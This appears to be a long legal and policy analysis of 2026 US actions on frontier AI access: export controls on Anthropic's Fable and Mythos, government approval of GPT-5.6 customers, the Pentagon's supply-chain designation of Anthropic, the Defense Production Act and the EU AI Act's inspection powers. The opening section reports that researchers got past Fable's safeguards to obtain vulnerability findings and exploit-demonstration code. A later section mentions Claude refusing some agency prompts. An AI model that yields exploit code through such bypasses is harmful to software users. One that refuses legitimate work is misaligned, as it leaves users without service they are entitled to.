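The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, switching Fable off took very little capability away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, although it also reports that testers at Commerce's own AI centre considered the safeguards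 extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He did not exempt Fable, the version with more safeguards, so for a few days nobody could use it while selected organisations could use Mythos 5. This makes some sense if the government was mainly concerned about who the users were, since it could vet a short list of organisations but not the public. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models.

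| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

The negotiations changed the product for all users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. HSF Kramer says Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic collects this data, it could obey another order of this kind without cutting off Americans, which would also give the government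 less reason to avoid issuing one.

### Customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6

CNN's Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. On 25 June Sam Altman told staff in a memo, first reported by The Information, that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

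OpenAI announced the limited release the next day and argued in the same post that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Gold also describes confusion among AI companies about who was in charge, because the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic came from Commerce.

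In July the approvals seemed to be spreading. CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* connects this to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched that week. One of CNBC's sources said that under Gold Eagle the White House would decide which companies could use new models.

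### A review framework that few people have read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was finished and that industry representatives would discuss it at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, adds that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

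Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. The preview had largely left out open-source developers. A company that has read the framework can plan its tests and release dates around it, while a small developer that has not may not know whether its model is covered.

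By 13 October the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who can read it, and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. An allied safety institute negotiating for access would want to know the answer to the last question before spending months on a contract.

The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. On 3 December officials met the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions only milestones under the accord, such as minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days,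 by about the start of February.

Congress may be the first to make the framework public. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies and the White House's ties to industry among the subjects that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate.

### The letter's two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter cites two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown. Both apply only if the model is something Commerce controls and letting a foreigner query it counts as an export.

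Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. The design of a jet engine easily fits this definition. A frontier model is plainly an emerging technology in the everyday sense, but Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the letter does not identify anything for which Fable or Mythos is necessary.

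Commerce might answer that the models supply the information needed to build cyberattacks. This would be a reasonable argument about Mythos, but it is weaker for the behaviour that prompted the letter, because if Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, Fable is not necessary. Commerce would have had less trouble justifying control of the weights, which look more like information and which the Diffusion Rule had expressly covered, but the weights were not being transferred. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

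Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. This provision fits the government's concern much better. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and a hostile intelligence agency would presumably want to use it. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk has a factual basis in the public record.

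The letter was too broad. It covered every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, so a bookkeeper in Toronto needed a licence under a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Mayer Brown calls this use of the rule unprecedented. A Russian officer can pose as such a bookkeeper, and Anthropic had no means of checking. The government could cite this in the letter's defence, but the same argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service that a spy might find useful.

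Commerce had also taken a different view of remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of cloud-based software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. A French engineer who runs a calculation on an American server gets the answer but not the program, and someone who queries Fable is in much the same position. Companies across the industry rely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think BIS lacks it now.

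The opinions do not settle the matter. They are an agency's advice about older products, and the agency can change its position, although US courts generally expect it to acknowledge and explain the change. Commerce could also argue that a model differs from the cloud software of 2009 because it can write new attack code on request. Mayer Brown mentions a similar, narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS is concerned about the models' offensive outputs and is not claiming authority over AI models in general. But on that reading, Commerce should have controlled the dangerous outputs and had no reason to stop foreign customers from using Fable for harmless tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

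Congress may also have to act before an agency can routinely approve model releases. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the major questions doctrine, under which US courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. It concludes that an approval system for models would need new legislation. A letter to one company is a smaller step, but a letter combined with approval of individual customers comes close to such a system.

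If access counts as an export, the military-intelligence rule could probably have supported a letter limited to particular countries and users. But neither ground seems to support the letter that Lutnick signed.

### When a request leaves no real choice

The White House denies that it decides who gets a model. An official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) repeats an argument its author made in early June, that the order really created an involuntary approval regime, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. HSF Kramer describes a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

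Whether a government's request not to release a model is an exercise of power depends on what officials would do if the company refused. It is only a request if they would accept the refusal, but if the company agrees because it expects them to shut down its product otherwise, officials have forbidden the release without issuing an order.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI's situation was closer to the second case. Altman's memo came 13 days after the government had forced Anthropic, a competitor, to withdraw its best models, and OpenAI agreed to a process that it openly disliked. Nobody has published evidence that an official threatened OpenAI, though the government hardly needed to make an explicit threat after its action against Anthropic.

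OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree. It might have shared some of the government's concerns about cyberattacks, and CNN's source described the limited release as a path to a public one. Companies often do things they dislike to stay on good terms with a government, and this is not always the result of coercion. But here the government had just shown it could cut off a model's users on a Friday with 90 minutes' notice.

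The official's denial may therefore be accurate in the legal sense, because no law requires approval. But if OpenAI can add a customer only after an official accepts the name, that official has a veto in practice. The veto does not depend much on whether Lutnick's letter was lawful, because a developer that challenged a similar letter could lose months of sales before the judgment, even if it won.

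Anthropic's conduct after 30 June supports this reading. The licence requirement for Mythos 5 no longer applied, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about extending access to its other Glasswing partners. The Next Web goes further, concluding that the government has acquired "de facto distribution authority" over frontier AI. That seems too strong, since the July report rests on two anonymous sources and a developer can still refuse a customer the government favours.

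### The security case for acting quickly

The government had a good reason to act quickly, because a working bypass can spread online within hours and a new regulation can take many months. Even Mark and Scher, who consider approval of model releases a sound policy, worry that administrative procedure is too slow for AI. Hosted access is also easy to restore. Anthropic had Fable back online the day after the controls ended, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital's computers. If officials could not tell on 12 June whether Amazon's researchers had found a minor gap or a way around all of Fable's safeguards, stopping access first and investigating afterwards was defensible.

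This argument is stronger for the first few days than for the full eighteen. Trying the same tasks on older models should not take over two weeks, and the results were directly relevant to whether the letter was worth keeping. The need for speed also doesn't justify keeping the framework secret for months. Officials may need to hide the tests they use to measure cyberattack skills, but they could still publish which developers are covered, how long a review takes and how to challenge the result.

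Some supporters of government action made similar complaints. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that a government may properly recall dangerous models. But he called the handling of Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

Two proposals would make decisions less arbitrary and keep much of the speed. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use 0Y521, a holding category in the export regulations, to publish technical thresholds that would apply to every developer. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to score how serious a bypass is. The scale covers how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If the government adopted a scale like this, it could announce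 in advance what score would lead to a shutdown. Amazon's discovery would probably score low for added ability, at least on Anthropic's evidence. But companies should not write the scale alone, because they have a financial interest in low scores.

### Whether a release veto restricts speech

The First Amendment could limit a government's veto, because publishing software sometimes counts as speech. In the 1990s, arms export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal district court accepted that this requirement restrained his speech. Mark and Scher report that the appeals court did not extend speech protection to object code, because it instructs a machine and does not communicate with people. The case ended without a binding precedent.

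Weights probably fall outside the protection for the same reason, but Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people write with a model's help. A customer might therefore argue that the government took away a tool for speaking. That argument would be hard to win against a control aimed at cyberattacks, especially if other models remained available.

US courts are suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop speech in advance rather than punish it afterwards. Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which a government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A licensing system for model releases or API access would be an administrative prior restraint, which they consider easier to defend because a proper system gives applicants procedural safeguards.

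The government's approach looks weakest in its procedure. The letter to Anthropic allowed 90 minutes. A developer cannot show that it meets the standard in a framework it has not read, and a judge would have trouble telling whether officials had acted because of a danger or because they disliked the company. There was already suspicion of the second motive, since Anthropic was in court against the government over military use of its models when the letter arrived. A published standard with a right of appeal would remove much of this objection, though a ban on a paper about training methods would still have to pass the stricter test.

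### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled it would seek an injunction against enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes its claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion argued, among other things, that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

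A week later the government lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case without a ruling on whether the letter was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic had the most direct interest in a ruling but chose to negotiate.

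Export cases have become moot before, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot after the State Department stopped its policy of denying licences to the exporter. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a case about files for 3D-printed guns, the government argued that the claims were moot because the State Department no longer controlled the files' export.

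A government can therefore impose a control for a few weeks, get what it wants and lift the control before a judge rules on it. US courts can sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and keeps ending too soon for a ruling. Legion withdrew before anyone could test whether that exception applied, so the next company to receive such a letter will know little more about its legality than Anthropic did.

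### What export controls can do once weights are public

A licence requirement works because somebody holds the item and can refuse to send it, but nobody can withhold a model's weights once the developer has published them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if they apply at the right chokepoints.

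Hardware is the obvious thing to control, because almost anyone can store the weights, but running a large model for thousands of users takes a lot of expensive chips. A government can also control access to better models that nobody has published yet. This makes it harder for a foreign developer to collect those models' replies and use them to improve an open model through distillation. Neither measure does much to stop a small group from running a capable model it has already downloaded if it can rent or buy a few machines.

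Export controls are also poorly suited to keeping foreign models out, because they govern what leaves a country. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that administration officials have suggested they might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. The article opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Such a rule would have to apply before publication, while the developer can still change the model.

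R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. For the Amazon bypass, Anthropic's tests suggest the latter, because Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities. An essay in Lawfare argues more broadly against relying on denial to keep the United States ahead.

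Delay can still be valuable. If a model is the first to find a particular kind of flaw, a few months of restricted access may let defenders fix much of the affected software before attackers get a similar model. How long such a lead lasts is uncertain. According to The Next Web, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, within weeks of Fable's return, and it matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark.

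## When a government demands access for itself or its appointees

While access to a model is restricted, whoever has it has an advantage that a government may want for itself. An export veto cannot provide that advantage. Commerce could use its letter to stop Anthropic from serving a bookkeeper in Toronto, but making Anthropic serve the US Army would have required a power to compel access.

A government that compels access to a model has to show that it needs that model, that it cannot get what it needs elsewhere, and that it will keep to its stated purpose. To forbid a transfer, it has to show instead that the transfer is dangerous enough to outweigh the developer's freedom to sell. That argument does not support compelled access, because a model's danger is a poor reason to give it to one more user. A government that compels access also judges its own case, because it both authorises the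 access and receives it.

Compelled access is easier to defend when the government only wants to inspect. A health inspector may enter a restaurant kitchen to protect the customers, and a government's reason for a veto is much the same. A government that wants to run a model for its own purposes is more like one that takes over the kitchen to feed its troops. States do that in wars, but usually under a statute and for payment. The European Union's powers are for inspection, whereas the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model.

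### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

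The two remaining limits were promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Judge Lin found that once a Claude model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon therefore had de facto control over the models it already used, and wanted to be released from its promise about how to use them. It still depended on Anthropic for later models, because the company replaces a deployed Claude with a newly trained one rather than updating it like ordinary software.

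Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without a human and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with Americans' data. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but objected to a company holding a veto over the military. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit.

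It would be a serious problem if a commander had to wait for a company to answer the phone. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues more generally that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on. This is a good reason for the government to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to force Anthropic to sell, particularly as Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors.

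Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that if Anthropic refused, Hegseth might declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make it provide the service anyway. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national defence and the second implies that it is essential.

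Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, but it still demanded some service from the company. Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon during the transition, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful.

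According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If this is accurate, the Pentagon can work with restrictions very similar to the ones it punished Anthropic for keeping. The exact contract language may matter, though, and in February Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as theatre.

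### One dispute, two court results

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March under two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocks the government's measures | 8 April: the court leaves the designation in place |
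| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins most claims | 25 September: the government wins, 2–1 |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction is in force | Anthropic's request for a rehearing is pending |

Judge Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had not given it a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a risk, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. Michael gave the government's whole rationale in a four-page memo, written after Hegseth had announced the result. Two days after signing it, Michael emailed Amodei that they were very close to a deal, which makes it hard to believe he considered Anthropic a saboteur.

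The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, applied a broader statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and read ambiguous language in the government's favour. The majority did not require hostile intent. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and, according to the court, Anthropic had objected to a planned operation. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malice under this statute too.

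The courts' views of the evidence differed about as much as the statutes did. Judge Lin noted that the Centers for Disease Control had been using an ordinary commercial version of Claude when the model refused the agency's prompts, and that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the operation in question. The D.C. Circuit gave past refusals more weight, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the court for relying on problems that Anthropic had already resolved. A refusal by a commercial model is some evidence about how Claude might behave, but weak evidence about a version built for the military, which the Pentagon tests before use.

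On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Jared Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Samuel Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

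Neither court decided whether the Pentagon could have compelled Anthropic to provide the model, but the Washington ruling makes a compulsory order less necessary. If declining a contract term can make a company a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon can demand access and exclude the companies that refuse. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but it can also make its contractors drop a company from defence work, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that contractors need to remove Claude only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing, so the pressure on Anthropic depends partly on how many such directions the Pentagon sends.

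### Whether the Defense Production Act is still in force

During the February dispute, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* that Trump had since invoked the Act, on 22 October, to offer financial incentives for oil production and refining.

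Trump's memo is fairly good but indirect evidence that the Defense Production Act was renewed, because a presidential memo cannot revive an expired statute. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) shows that he relied on section 303, which is in Title III and covers funding. The power to compel companies is in Title I, but the same expiry clause has governed both titles. If Title III was in force in October, Title I probably was too.

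It is less clear how long any extension would last. Congress often attaches short extensions of expiring laws to stopgap funding bills, and the current stopgap ends on 11 December 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). If Congress extended the Act that way, the power to compel would lapse on that date unless Congress acted again.

The oil memo also shows how far presidents stretch the idea of national defence. Colin Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic policy. That history would help a president who wanted to apply the Act to AI. But paying a refinery to expand, as the October memo did, is much easier to justify than ordering a company to give up its model.

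### Three demands the government could make under the Act

Title I lets the president require a company to perform government contracts before its other contracts, require it to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. Rozenshtein points out that government departments use the first power regularly, but the wider ones have hardly been used since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminium. The Act's strength therefore depends on what the government orders.

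If the Pentagon wants more capacity on Anthropic's existing Claude service than the company has to spare, it can use the Defense Production Act to place a "rated order", which Anthropic must by law fill before serving its commercial customers. The Act also protects Anthropic from damages if it breaks other contracts in order to comply. Departments already routinely use rated orders for software and IT services.

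But a priority order would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because the Pentagon would have gotten Claude sooner but with both limits still in the contract. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may normally reject such an order if the buyer won't accept the company's regularly established terms of sale.

If the government demands the same service without usage limits, the outcome depends on whether the limits are part of the product. The government would argue that Claude has the same weights and abilities with or without a usage policy, so the demand is for an existing product on new terms. Anthropic would reply that it sells the service only with those limits. If Anthropic is right, the government is ordering something new, and Commerce's regulations normally let a company refuse to supply an item it does not supply to others.

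Judge Lin's findings, though made for a different purpose, would help both sides. Anthropic cannot enforce its two limits technically, which suggests they are not part of the product itself. But the Pentagon's usage policy has always contained them, which makes them about as regularly established as a term can be. The government could try to get around that argument, because the right to reject an order applies only if Commerce has not directed otherwise. It could also use the allocation power, whose reference to "such conditions" is very broad.

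Rozenshtein thinks this breadth arguably favours the government, although he cites the legal scholar Charlie Bullock's view that neither side is certain to win. The history favours Anthropic, because sharing out scarce copper is quite different from deleting two clauses from a contract. The government would also find it harder to argue that the order was necessary because the Pentagon has other suppliers, though the Act requires only that the president consider it necessary or appropriate.

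**A retrained model or a copy of the weights** The government might order Anthropic to train Claude not to refuse military tasks, which looks much more like demanding a new product. The government could argue that the Act covers this, because its definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies produce things they do not ordinarily supply. The major questions doctrine would also count against the government.

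The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, partly because Congress had not given the government that authority. The Defense Production Act is a much better basis for compulsion than the All Writs Act, the general procedural law the FBI relied on. Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment question. Courts have not settled whether a developer's choices about how its model behaves count as expression. If they do, the government would be compelling Anthropic to express values it rejects.

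An order for a copy of the weights would avoid most of this, because the Pentagon could do the retraining itself. The Act's definition of materials covers products and technical information, and the government could argue that weights are one or the other. It could add that Anthropic already provides models to run on Pentagon systems. But running a model is different from having the right to copy, alter and redistribute it, and a developer that has never sold that right could reasonably call it an item it does not supply.

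The Act's history also counts against this demand. The original 1950 Act had a separate Title II that let the president requisition property, with compensation, but Congress let that title lapse in 1953. Congress would hardly have needed Title II if the allocation power already let the president take what he wanted. The present Act therefore gives the government a strong basis for demanding priority service, a doubtful one for demanding service without limits, and a weak one for demanding retraining or a copy of the weights.

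Because wilful disobedience is a crime, a company that received a doubtful order would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order within days, as Bullock expects. That works reasonably well if the dispute is over a contract term, because a judge can restore the term. If the government demanded a copy of the weights, the company would need the restraining order before handing the copy over.

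### Steel mills and pesticide data

A president who found the Act too narrow might claim the power as commander-in-chief. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The justices held, by six votes to three, that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. The Defense Production Act then contained a seizure procedure, but the government had not followed it, calling it too cumbersome for the crisis.

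Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence than the majority's. He held that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A priority order for Claude would fall in the first group. An order to hand over the weights would fall in the second at best, and Anthropic would put it in the third, because Congress once gave presidents a requisition power and then let it expire.

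*Youngstown* gives less protection against a government that only withdraws its business. Anthropic relied on the case in California, but Judge Lin rejected that part of its claim, finding that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded any constitutional authority when he told agencies to stop using Claude. Unlike Truman, who had seized the steel mills, Trump was telling his own agencies what to use.

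Even if Congress authorised the government to take a model's weights, it might have to pay. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned health and safety data that the chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency in order to register pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government owes compensation if it takes them. Whether it had taken Monsanto's depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it handed the data over:

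- From 1972 to 1978 a statute promised confidentiality. Using or disclosing the data contrary to that promise could be a taking.
- After 1978 the statute told companies how the agency would use and disclose their data. Monsanto could not complain when it submitted data on those terms.
- Before 1972 there was no such promise, and the Court found no taking.

If weights are trade secrets, a developer that supplied a model under a contract limiting its use would be in a position similar to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978. The government could respond that the Defense Production Act predates every AI company, so a developer of militarily useful technology should expect orders under it. That argument would be stronger for an order demanding priority service, which is common, than for one demanding a copy of the weights, which no developer has had much reason to expect.

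*Monsanto* gives limited protection to a developer worried about misuse. The Court did not let the company block the disclosure in advance and left it to claim money afterwards. The amount would also be difficult to set. The developer could keep selling the model and might lose little if the Pentagon kept its copy secret, but a leak would destroy the trade secret and much of its value. Any payment would go to the developer, not to the people a leaked model might harm.

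### The European Union's power to inspect a model

The EU's AI Act lets regulators access a model to examine it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to use fines to enforce these rules for what the Act calls general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for the technical documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to judge compliance. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to make such a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

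Article 92 covers access to the model itself. It belongs to the Commission, acting through its AI Office, so a national regulator or an army cannot use it. Before a request for access, several things have to happen or may happen:

1. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.
2. It needs one of two grounds. Either the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or it is investigating systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from the scientific panel can prompt the second kind of investigation.
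3. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the model's internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
4. The Commission sends a request that states its legal basis, purpose and reasons, sets a deadline, and warns of the fines for refusing.

Article 92 allows access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights, but the wording is broad enough to support white-box work on the developer's servers. A demand for a full copy of the weights would be much harder to justify, because evaluations seldom require one and EU law expects official measures to be proportionate.

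The Commission may appoint experts to do the evaluation, including members of the scientific panel. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. Having the Commission choose the experts avoids a weakness of the embedded-evaluator programmes, in which the company being examined chooses its examiners. But the independence requirement may exclude some of the people who know these models best. An evaluator that works inside Anthropic or OpenAI under contract might have trouble showing that it is independent, and the Commission would have to find comparable skill elsewhere.

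A provider that refuses access, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to ignoring a request for documents or answering it misleadingly. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which may matter more to a large developer than the fine.

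The Commission does not appear to have announced a request for access under Article 92 in the first months it has held these powers. ENISA got access to Mythos through months of negotiation, whereas a formal request comes with a deadline. The power to make one may also make companies more willing to grant access without a formal request, much as Lutnick's letter made Washington's later requests harder to refuse. Unlike the letter, the AI Act publicly sets out the grounds for a request and the penalty for refusing it.

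### Audits that a statute requires

A legislature can also require a developer to undergo an audit without giving the government access. Illinois SB 315 is the leading US state example of writing audits of frontier developers into law. Under such a law, the developer can no longer choose whether to be examined, as it can under a voluntary promise such as the White House Accord. But a duty to have an audit does not settle how much of the model the auditor may see or who will read the report.

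California has moved towards audits more slowly. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit. In October 2026 OpenAI wrote to Newsom in favour of annual independent audits, Broadband Breakfast reported. The following month, California's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices, and the suit may lead to a court-ordered inspection.

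Under SB 1047 the developer would have hired its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts. This is cheap for the state and lets auditors build expertise, but it gives them a reason to please the developer. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by setting standards for independence or by letting a regulator approve the auditor. They should also specify what access auditors get. An auditor who may only read documents could confirm that a company has a safety policy, but would struggle to tell whether the policy's assumptions about the model's behaviour are correct.

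The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal, so it gives no official or auditor a right of access. A federal law could replace state rules with one standard, which would save developers from repeating similar audits. It could also weaken oversight if Congress replaced the state laws with a vaguer duty. The terms to compare are who selects the auditor, whether the auditor can query the model with its safeguards off, and whether anyone outside the company sees the full findings.

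Trade secret law also affects these choices. A statute can send confidential details to an auditor bound to secrecy without destroying the developer's trade secret. If the statute also let the state publish architectural details or weights, the developer would have a much stronger claim under *Monsanto*. A legislature can avoid most of this problem by making the auditor's conclusions public and keeping the technical evidence confidential.

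### Who sees the model and who can object

| Regime | Who asks | Purpose | Who else may see the model | Where the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president, usually through a department | The government's own use, for national defence | Contractors, if the order covers them | The Commerce Department, then federal court |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission, sometimes at the scientific panel's request | To check compliance or support the panel's work | Nobody sees the model; the request covers documents and information | The Commission, then the EU courts |
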